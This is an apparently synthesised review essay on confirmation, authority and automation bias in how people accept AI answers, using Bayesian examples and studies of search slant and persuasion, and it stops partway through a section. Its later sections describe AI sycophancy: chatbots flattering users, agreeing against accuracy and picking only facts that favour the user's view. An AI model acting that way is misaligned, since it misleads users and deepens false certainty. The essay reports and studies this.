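# Confirmation Bias, Authority Bias and Automation Bias in the Acceptance of AI-Generated Information

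## The three biases and when accepting an answer is a mistake

Confirmation bias, authority bias and automation bias are tendencies that can lead a person to accept a false statement without good reason. All three predate chatbots. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, traces the idea of confirmation bias at least as far back as Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that the mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Chatbots now give people more statements to accept. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to answer in ordinary language. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. Each of them has to decide whether to accept each answer, reject it or look further.

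The three biases affect the decision to accept an answer in different ways. With confirmation bias, the decision depends on how well the answer fits what the person already believes. With authority bias, it depends on how authoritative the source seems. With automation bias, the person relies on the machine's answer instead of doing the checking they would otherwise have done.

Confirmation bias affects both how people search for evidence and how they weigh it. Nickerson uses the term mostly for a process people do not notice in themselves, unlike a lawyer's deliberately one-sided case, and he reports that it appears even when people have no stake in the question. People usually try to discredit contrary evidence or explain it away rather than ignore it outright, while they accept supporting evidence without challenging it. A related habit is to ask only how well an observation fits one's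 own hypothesis, and never how well it fits a rival one. A person with this habit cannot tell when an observation fits both hypotheses equally well and is therefore evidence for neither.

Authority bias means giving a claim more credit than the source's record warrants because the source seems to have expertise or standing. Someone who trusts a chatbot on spelling because it has almost always been right on spelling is not showing this bias, since the record supports the trust. Automation researchers rarely name authority bias separately and usually call it "overtrust". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) comes closest to isolating it. The paper distinguishes a weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong one, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the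 machine anyway. It interprets the strong form as deference to a higher authority. That form is mostly authority bias directed at a machine, although a person may also override contrary evidence because it is unwelcome, which would be confirmation bias.

The remaining term, automation bias, refers here to the failure to check. The classic definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues take from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People who rely on cues in this way can act on wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an omission error). Developing the same idea in 2000, Skitka and colleagues argued that people do this mainly to save effort and that believing the machine is superior plays only a small part. Other writers use the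 term more broadly. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which also covers people who did check.

The broad usage is understandable because the causes occur together. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. The effect of effort is consistent with automation bias in the narrow sense. The effect of attitudes looks more like authority bias, though a favourable attitude might also be a reason not to check.

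### Wrong answers that were reasonable to accept

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, and these outcomes alone don't show that a person is biased. Suppose an AI is right 85 times in 100 and a person has nothing else to go on. Accepting every answer produces 15 errors, all of which count as overreliance. If the person tries to be more critical by rejecting ten answers at random, they will on average reject eight or nine right answers to catch one or two wrong ones. Accepting every answer is therefore the best policy available, despite the 15 errors.

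Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that scoring people by outcomes leads to contradictory conclusions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet when researchers sort the individual decisions in such experiments, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the usual definition of appropriate reliance (take the advice when it is right, reject it when it is wrong). That definition doesn't separate a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right from a mistaken choice about a particular answer, given everything the person can see. It also treats all errors alike, although following the AI loses little on average when one's own judgement was about equally likely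 to be right, and a lot when one's own judgement was clearly better. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and wants the best expected result.

This matters in practice because simply deferring to the AI can work well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people without specialist knowledge difficult questions on which the AI, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was correct most of the time but not always. A participant who knew nothing about the subject and accepted every answer could expect to score about 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. They suggest that part of that gain may have come from people answering from their own knowledge where they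 had it and deferring otherwise. People who follow this rule can outperform the model without ever finding an error by examining its arguments.

Showing that someone was biased therefore takes more than showing that they accepted a wrong answer. For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires the presence of contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing the bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but is not if no such contradiction is in view. They also exclude cases where an unreasonable workload left the operator no chance to check. Accepting an answer should therefore be judged by what the person could have known and what a careful reader with the same access would have concluded.

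### The benchmark in odds

For a yes-or-no question, or any question with two possible answers, probability theory gives that careful reader an exact form. Call the answers A and B, and suppose the AI says B. Then, for B,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{1-r} \times \text{likelihood ratio of the other evidence}$$

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Odds above 1 mean that B is the better bet. The odds before the reader sees the AI's answer express their prior belief and how strongly they hold it.

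The letter r stands for the AI's reliability, the share of questions of this kind that it answers correctly. An overall accuracy figure can hide a weak subject, so r has to be specific to the kind of question. At r = 50%, the fraction r/(1−r) equals 1 and the AI's answer changes nothing, as with a coin toss. At 85% the fraction is about 5.7, at 97% about 32 and at 99% it is 99. Because it rises so steeply near 100%, mistaking an 85% source for a 97% one, a difference of only 12 percentage points, multiplies the weight given to its answer almost sixfold. The fraction also assumes that the AI is equally reliable whichever answer is true. If a model answers "yes" too often, its "yes" should carry less weight than r/(1−r).

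The likelihood ratio is the probability of the other evidence if B were true, divided by its probability if A were true. A document that favours A by 20 to 1 has a ratio of 1/20 for B. Nickerson finds that people neglect this comparison when they attend to a single hypothesis.

Multiplying the terms is legitimate only if they are independent once the truth is fixed, meaning that knowing one gives you no further information about the others. This condition can easily fail with an LLM. If the model's answer came from the same document that the reader then consults, that document is counted twice. If the reader's question showed a leaning towards B and the model's answer was adapted to match it, a tendency called sycophancy, then the agreement partly reflects the reader's own opinion.

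*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same structure to model decisions made with AI help. Its term for the AI's output is more general, but equals r/(1−r) when the reader knows only how often the AI is right. The model represents misweighted evidence by raising each term to a power. A power of 1 gives the term the correct weight, a power above 1 gives it too much, and a power between 0 and 1 gives it too little. In this model, too high a power on the AI's output represents anchoring bias, the failure to move far enough from a figure or answer already in view, and too high a power on the prior represents confirmation bias.

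### Three routes to one error

The numbers in the following example are invented. A reader gives answer B a probability of 60%. An AI that is right 85% of the time on such questions also answers B, but a record the reader could consult favours A by 20 to 1. A careful reader multiplies the corresponding odds for B (1.5, 5.67 and 1/20), gets about 0.43, or a probability of roughly 30%, and rejects B, while three other readers accept it.

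| Reader | Odds for B | Confidence in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 1.5 × 5.67 × 1/20 ≈ 0.43 | about 30% | rejects B |
| Never opens the record (automation bias) | 1.5 × 5.67 = 8.5 | about 90% | accepts B |
| Credits the AI with 97% reliability (authority bias) | 1.5 × 32.3 × 1/20 ≈ 2.4 | about 71% | accepts B |
| Reads the record but gives its log-odds half weight (confirmation bias) | 1.5 × 5.67 × 1/√20 ≈ 1.9 | about 66% | accepts B |

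Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Halving the record's log-odds therefore means taking the square root of its ratio, which shrinks evidence of 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. In the notation of Rastogi and colleagues, this reader has raised the record's ratio to the power of one half, and the reader who never opened the record has in effect raised it to the power of zero. Believing in 97% reliability raises the ratio for the AI's answer to a power of almost exactly 2, as if the reader had received the same answer from two independent machines.

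Errors in weighing the AI or the record need not be large to tip the decision. B wins if the reader credits the AI with more than about 93%, or gives the record less than about 71% of its proper weight. Overweighting the prior, which is how Rastogi and colleagues model confirmation bias, has much less effect here. A 60% leaning is so mild that the reader would have to raise it to more than the third power for this error alone to make B win. Prior belief can also justify acceptance. A reader who began at 90% for B and weighed everything correctly would end at about 72% and accept it. Taking congruent advice (advice that agrees with one's prior belief) therefore does not by itself show confirmation bias, though whether the 90% was warranted is a separate question.

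Decisions alone don't show which bias was at work, because all three people accept the same wrong answer. Asking how confident they are helps less than the table suggests, because each bias comes in degrees. A reader who studied the record and believed the AI to be 99% reliable would report about 88% confidence, nearly the same as the reader who never looked. Telling the biases apart requires knowing whether each person opened the record, how reliable they thought the AI was, and how they would have weighed the same record if they had leaned towards A. This calls for experiments that vary these factors separately. Even a log of who opened what can mislead. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people supervising a simulated life-support system and concluded that they could follow a wrong diagnosis for several reasons.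 Some checked incompletely, some found contradictory readings but discounted them, and some called up the readings without taking them in.

Common scoring rules would also produce different results for these readers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares the rules that researchers use. The traditional rule counts any final acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, so it would count all three. A newer rule, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, leaves the case unclassified, because a person who already leaned towards B may have been agreeing with the AI rather than following it. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a narrower measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. It would count none of the three, since their first judgements were all wrong. About three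 times in ten, however, B will be right. The careful reader's rejection is then scored as underreliance, while the biased readers' acceptance is scored as correct.

Whether the reader who skipped the record made a mistake depends on whether checking it was worth the effort. On the evidence this reader had seen, 90% was the correct figure. Suppose that records of this kind point to the right answer 20 times in 21. After the AI has said B, the record will then contradict it one time in seven. A reader who always checks and follows the record will be right about 95% of the time, against about 90% for one who never does. Those five or six points are well worth a minute's reading when the question concerns a drug dose, but perhaps not when it comes from a pub quiz. It also matters whether the AI's answer stopped the reader from looking, since some people would have left the record shut anyway.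 Finding out requires a comparison with people who have no machine. *Automation*, a study subtitled *Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, made this comparison using identical events in identical tasks. It attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid and found no general complacency that would explain them, although the aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err.

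## Confirmation bias in the questions people ask and the answers they credit

A person's prior beliefs can influence how they word a question to an AI system, how much they trust the answer and whether they look further. The wording largely determines what evidence they see, so someone who weighs every answer fairly can still end up with a one-sided view if all their questions invite the same kind of answer.

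### Choosing the question

In the classic experiment on confirmation bias, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover it, they proposed other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", which is much broader than the rules 2, 4, 6 brings to mind. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule.

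A typical wrong guess was that the numbers increase by two. A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time and announce the rule. Wason calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with the reasons a student had given to sets that fitted them. It averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. Students did not always abandon a rule when they learned it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student proposed still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. One student announced nearly the same rule three times, saying first that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that one always adds the same number.

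Wason took his results as evidence that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued more charitably that the students followed a "positive test strategy", testing cases where they expected to find the property in question. This differs from avoiding refutation, because a positive test can fail. Had Wason's rule been "three even numbers", a student testing "increasing by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have heard "no" and learned that the guess was wrong. Positive tests can't expose the error when everything that fits the guess also fits the true rule, and Wason had designed his puzzle that way.

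Klayman and Ha also worked out when positive tests are the better choice. Let *h* mean that the hypothesis picks out a case and *t* that the case really has the property. A positive test exposes an error with probability P(not *t* | *h*), the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out lacks the property. A negative test, on a case the hypothesis does not pick out, exposes one with probability P(*t* | not *h*). If the hypothesis picks out as many cases as really have the property, then

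$$P(\text{not } t \mid h) = \frac{1-P(t)}{P(t)} \times P(t \mid \text{not } h)$$

This is because when the two groups are the same size, there are as many false alarms as misses, but the false alarms are among fewer cases. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease and that a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 10, of whom 6 have it. Examining a patient the hypothesis picks out reveals an error 4 times in 10, while examining one of the other 990 reveals an error about once in 250 tries. With groups of equal size, positive tests reveal errors more often whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, and Klayman and Ha argue that most real questions are like this. In Wason's puzzle, the groups differ in size. About one set of three numbers in six is in increasing order, so the property is fairly rare, but "increasing by two" picks out far fewer sets.

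They also describe a variant by Tweney and colleagues (1980) that made the puzzle much easier. Instead of hearing "yes" or "no", participants heard that a set was either "DAX" or "MED", where DAX covered increasing sets and MED covered everything else. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual. But they treated MED as a second rule to discover, so their positive tests of MED gave them the information that negative tests of DAX would have. People may find it easier to investigate a rival hypothesis than to try to disprove their own.

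This defence of positive testing depends on getting a "no" when the truth is "no". Wason's participants could count on that, but a person who types "caffeine health benefits" into a search engine or a chatbot will get a list of benefits whether or not they outweigh the risks. Since the list is about equally probable in both cases, its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1 and it should barely change the reader's mind. "Is caffeine good for most adults?" is also a positive test, but the answer could be "no".

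*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) measured how often people search in this one-sided way and what happens to their beliefs, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses then rated the direction of each search term. The share of terms that leaned one way ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic impact of coronavirus. The lean correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this group said they had worded the search to confirm what they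 believed, and leaving them out made little difference, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

A slanted search can have a large effect on beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and had them run the search on Google. On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs then differed in the direction of their search terms, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). The wording alone did not explain the gap, since beliefs did not differ among 251 other people who saw identical, balanced results on caffeine under three different search terms. In a further study, 52% of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

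Leung and Urminsky repeated the test with answers from ChatGPT 3.5 in place of Google results. The gaps for petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy were all about half a standard deviation, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. The gap for crime was larger than with Google and the gap for nuclear energy was much smaller, so it is unclear from these studies whether a chatbot makes the problem better or worse.

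It is less clear how much the direction of a search term matters when people choose their own words. In Leung and Urminsky's study of 751 people, half searched for caffeine's health effects in their own terms and half used a balanced term. Each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 points afterwards in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The balanced term therefore weakened the link between prior and later beliefs, but most of the link remained. Leung and Urminsky attribute only about 0.05 of the 0.64 to the direction of the search term. The rest is not necessarily bias, since a person with good grounds for a belief should keep much of it after reading one page of results.

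Broadening the results did change people's beliefs. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. Unknown to them, one version of the chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer covering several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced version viewed the way mental abilities change with age more favourably (average rating 3.98 against 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. Asking people to broaden their own thinking worked less well. When Leung and Urminsky had participants imagine, before an assigned search on caffeine, how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, the gap in beliefs between the two search terms fell only from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

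These results show that the breadth of an answer affects beliefs, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because the studies did not score beliefs against a correct answer. Leung and Urminsky point out that where misinformation is common, broader results will dilute it for some people and expose others to it. They also expect a smaller effect on people who hold strong views that they resist changing.

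#### Conversation and the wording of prompts

Chatting with an LLM may itself encourage one-sided questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care in the United States, and write a short essay on it. Some used a conventional web search and others a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, 18 supporting, 20 opposing and 9 neutral. For each participant, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15 with the plain chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave links.

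People made about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is about half a query per person. The slant did not carry over into their essays, which were equally one-sided in all three groups, or into their stated attitudes, which hardly changed. One possible reason is that the chatbot worked from balanced documents and had instructions to stay neutral, so even leading questions got fairly balanced answers. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues removed that protection and found that a chatbot with opinions matching the user's made the questioning more one-sided. On why people ask more slanted questions in conversation, they point to earlier work showing that people use wordier and more subjective language when they talk to a search system than when they type keywords.

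Whether a slanted question gets a slanted answer depends on the kind of slant. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 160 prompts covering ten topics, giving each model every prompt ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and asked for a yes-or-no answer with a brief explanation. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that supported the user's view, or on those that challenged it. The other half had no such instruction, and their questions were worded either to match the belief or to contradict it. A model unaffected by the wording would answer in the direction of the slant 50% of the time, because each prompt had a counterpart slanted the other way.

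Explicit instructions had a strong effect on the models' answers, which followed them between 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time. Because 50% would mean no effect, these rates make the effect look smaller than it is. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, Adas and colleagues found a rate of 75%, which means that the share of "yes" answers differed by about 50 percentage points between the two instructions. Some models justified a "no" by citing curved surfaces, where the angles add up to something else. When users only stated a belief, the effect was much weaker. Agreement with the user ranged from 47% to 57% across the models and was reliably above 50% on only four of the ten topics.

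The experiment tested models without human users, so it does not measure how often people write such prompts or whether they believe the answers. A model that argues one side on request is also doing what the user asked. The danger is that users forget they asked for only one side. A good argument for their view then shows them only that such an argument can be made, which they probably already knew.

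### Judging the answer

Prior belief can also affect how people judge evidence they did not choose. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies to read, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. They switched the studies' research methods between participants, so the same method supported deterrence for some readers and counted against it for others. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted and more convincing, and reported being more sure of its original view after reading both studies. The second result relies on participants' own accounts of how their views had shifted, which are weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after.

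Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference when they gave participants two new articles after the search task, one on each side of the topic. On five-point scales, participants rated their trust at 3.8 for the article that matched their views and 3.2 for the other, and their agreement at 3.8 and 2.3. The gap in agreement was 0.8 points among web search users and 1.8 to 1.9 among chatbot users. This larger gap is hard to reconcile with the lack of any difference in attitudes or essays, and each chatbot group had fewer than 40 people, so the result needs replicating.

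Professional training does not seem to remove the preference. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's recommendations for triaging patients more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with help from an AI. The experts' final answers were closer to the AI's advice when that advice mirrored a mistake they had already made.

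Results of this second kind are hard to interpret. A pathologist who ignores the AI and keeps their first estimate will still end up close to any advice that happened to agree with that estimate. Closeness to congruent advice can therefore reflect stubbornness about one's own estimate, even in someone who gives the AI no extra credit. The trust ratings in Bashkirova and Krpan's study avoid this problem because participants rated the advice itself, but they are open to a different objection.

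#### When favouring agreement is rational

Trusting a source more because it agrees with you can be reasonable. If you have some grounds for your opinion, a source that shares it is more likely to be a good one. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic model based on this idea. In the model, readers who cannot directly check a newspaper's reports judge its quality partly by how well the reports fit what they already believe.

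How much more a reader should trust an AI that agrees with them depends on how sure they can justifiably be of their own answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is justifiably 80% sure of a yes-or-no answer. They think the AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time), so they estimate its reliability at 75%. The AI agrees with the reader when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the good AI and 0.56 for the mediocre one. By Bayes' rule, one agreement should raise the reader's estimate from 75% to about 77%, and one disagreement should lower it to about 71%. Even a reader who was certain of the answer would move only to 78% or 66%, and a reader who was 50% sure would have no reason to change the estimate.

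The adjustment also applies only to the AI's later answers. The reader should weigh the current answer at the original 75%, because their own opinion is already in the calculation as the prior. If they use that opinion to raise their trust in the AI and then use that higher trust to support the opinion, they count the same evidence twice.

This helps separate the two results of Lord, Ross and Lepper. A supporter of the death penalty could reasonably conclude that the study finding no deterrence was more likely to be flawed. But if the two studies seemed equally sound before their results were known, then in this simple model their opposite findings cancel out and the reader's confidence should not change, whereas double counting would increase it. The psychologists' expertise probably justified some extra trust in an AI that agreed with them, but we would need to know how accurate their own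 judgements were to tell whether they trusted it too much.

The argument is also unconvincing when the AI's agreement is sycophantic. Stated beliefs had a small effect in the tests by Adas and colleagues, which suggests that sycophancy need not undermine the argument for most simple yes-or-no questions. The same inference does not extend to the explicit instructions in their tests.

#### Conversations that change minds

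People don't simply throw out unwelcome answers, and an LLM can talk some of them out of a firmly held belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 American participants to each describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence they found persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

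In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well under either description, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than any view of the machine as an impartial authority. But persuasive arguments need not be true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Without its usual safeguards, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it.

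These experiments count against the strong claim that people cannot take in evidence against their own side, and they fit Leung and Urminsky's finding that people respond to broader results when they get them. But they don't test the other two choices, because the researchers decided that the model would argue against the participant, and the participants had agreed to a conversation of fixed length. At home, a believer could ask for the best evidence that the moon landings were faked and close the chat after reading it.

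### Deciding when to stop

Wason's students differed in how long they tested as well as in what they tested. Those whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 8 sets of numbers on average before announcing it, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. The instructions may have caused some of this haste, because they asked students to find the rule with as few sets as possible. Testing for longer would not have been enough by itself, because a student who proposed only sets that increased by two could never have discovered that "increasing by two" was the wrong rule.

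The same limitation appears in online search. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for the health effects of caffeine in their own words and prompted half of them to search a second time. The correlation between beliefs before and after searching was 0.58 for people who searched once and 0.73 for those who searched twice. The difference could be due to chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that searching again made people's final beliefs depend less on their initial ones.

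People can also mislead themselves by accepting a welcome answer but searching further after an unwelcome one. A reader with a wrong opinion who consults one source that is right 75% of the time has a 25% chance of finding support for that opinion. If the reader can consult up to three such sources, each independent of the others, and stops only when one agrees, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The harm comes from dismissing the sources that disagreed as failed searches. If the reader counted them, the extra searching would be harmless, because two sources against one is still evidence against the opinion.

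People may use chatbots this way, since rewording a question takes seconds. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, argues without new data that users often stop as soon as they get a fluent and coherent answer, and that a consultation can look like an investigation while in fact confirming what the user already thought. Sharma and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence on this, and it is mixed. Participants had to make at least three queries and averaged 3.2 with web search and 3.5 with the chatbots, so most stopped about as soon as they were allowed to. However, chatbot users stopped no sooner than web search users.

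## Agreeable AI systems and unfounded certainty

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A reader who rewords a question until some source agrees is seeking agreement, but a sycophantic AI system provides it at the first attempt, even to someone who asked an open question and mentioned their own view only in passing. The system can endorse a false claim, praise the person who made it, or state only true facts but choose the ones that support the user's view. This selection is hard to notice because a reader can check every statement and find nothing wrong.

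### How an unbiased reader goes wrong

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that selected examples can mislead even a reader who has no confirmation bias. It models this reader as an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

1. The reader has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, p(*h* | *d*₀).
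2. The reader tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, drawn at random in proportion to those probabilities. Someone who is 60% sure of A therefore names A 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot returns an example *d* drawn from p(*d* | *h*\*), which is the kind of example that would be common if *h*\* were true. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and draw its example from the world.
4. The reader assumes that the example did come from the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

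The reader's only mistake is the assumption in the last step. To see what it does to beliefs, Batista and Griffiths average the reader's new belief in *h* over every hypothesis the reader might have named and every example the chatbot might have returned:

$$\sum_{d}\;\sum_{h^*} p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)} \;=\; p(h\mid d_0)$$

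The denominator is the probability the reader assigned to seeing *d* before it arrived. The inner sum over *h*\* is the probability that the chatbot actually returns *d*. These are equal because the chatbot in effect draws its examples from the reader's own beliefs, so they cancel. The remaining terms sum to p(*h* | *d*₀), the reader's starting belief. On average, the conversation does not change the reader's beliefs, whatever the truth is.

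Readers' average confidence can stay the same while individual readers grow more certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 60% sure of A, but B is true, and that three-quarters of examples favour whichever is true. The sycophantic chatbot returns an example favouring A with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. Such an example raises the reader's confidence in A to about 82%, and an example favouring B lowers it to about 33%. The average stays at 60%, since 0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 33% ≈ 60%. An unbiased chatbot would return an example favouring B three times in four, and average confidence in A would fall to about 45%.

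Over many rounds, nearly every reader of the sycophantic chatbot becomes almost certain of either A or B. About 60% settle on A and 40% on B, so the average belief in A is still 60%, and the same would happen if A were true. Readers of the unbiased chatbot all end up close to certain of B, which is true in this example.

Average confidence in A stays unchanged only because, in the second step, readers sometimes name a hypothesis they think less likely. If they always named their favourite, average confidence in A would rise from 60% to about 70% after one example. Readers whose favourite is wrong would then, on average, move away from the truth.

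Correcting a user's mistaken assumption that a chatbot is impartial helps only partly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations with a similar model and counted how often simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Half of those who assumed the chatbot was impartial did so when every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence. Fewer did when it could report only true facts, but the rate still rose with the share of sycophantic replies.

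Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and continually estimated how sycophantic it was. These users were misled much less often, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they noticed the sycophancy and discounted the replies. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled these informed users more than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication. The exact rates mean little because they depend on arbitrary settings, such as the strength of each piece of evidence, but Chandra and colleagues report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on these settings.

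### A test with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people recruited online. They used a version of Wason's puzzle in which a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 chose the sets of numbers. The rule was "all three numbers must be even". Everyone started with 2, 4, 6 and saw two more sets. After each set, participants wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to be right. All the sets in the confirming, disconfirming and random versions fitted the true rule, so these versions differed only in which examples of the rule people saw.

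| Version of the chatbot | How it chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | from a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | to conflict with the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | no instruction about examples, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
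| Default | no instruction about examples or tone | 5.9% |

Confidence showed the opposite pattern. Between the first and last ratings, it rose by 9.5 points with confirming examples and 5.4 points with the default chatbot, and it fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming examples and 56.8 points with random ones. The clearest evidence of unfounded certainty comes from people who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points after confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points after disconfirming ones.

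The evidence on finding the rule is less clear. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that confirming examples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did only narrowly worse than the disconfirming one (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). Random examples led to far more discoveries than any other condition. One likely reason is that a disconfirming example only has to refute the current guess. The set 2, 8, 14 refutes "increases by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", a guess that random examples would soon refute as well.

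Drop-out was also uneven. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Confused participants may have been the most likely to leave, which could have inflated the success rate with random examples, though not by enough to explain it. Even if 16% of the group had left without giving a final rule and all of them would have failed, the rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, which is still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

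The reason the default chatbot did so badly is less clear. Batista and Griffiths interpret its behaviour as sycophantic, and its results were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming version. But 8, 10, 12 is also the obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, so a chatbot that never saw the participant's guess might have offered it too. The experiment did not test such a chatbot. The effect on the participant would be the same either way, but making the chatbot less agreeable would help only if agreeableness were the cause.

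### Quarrels and political opinions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conduct, which matters more to people than the answer to a number puzzle. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. When the vote had gone against the poster, the models still affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

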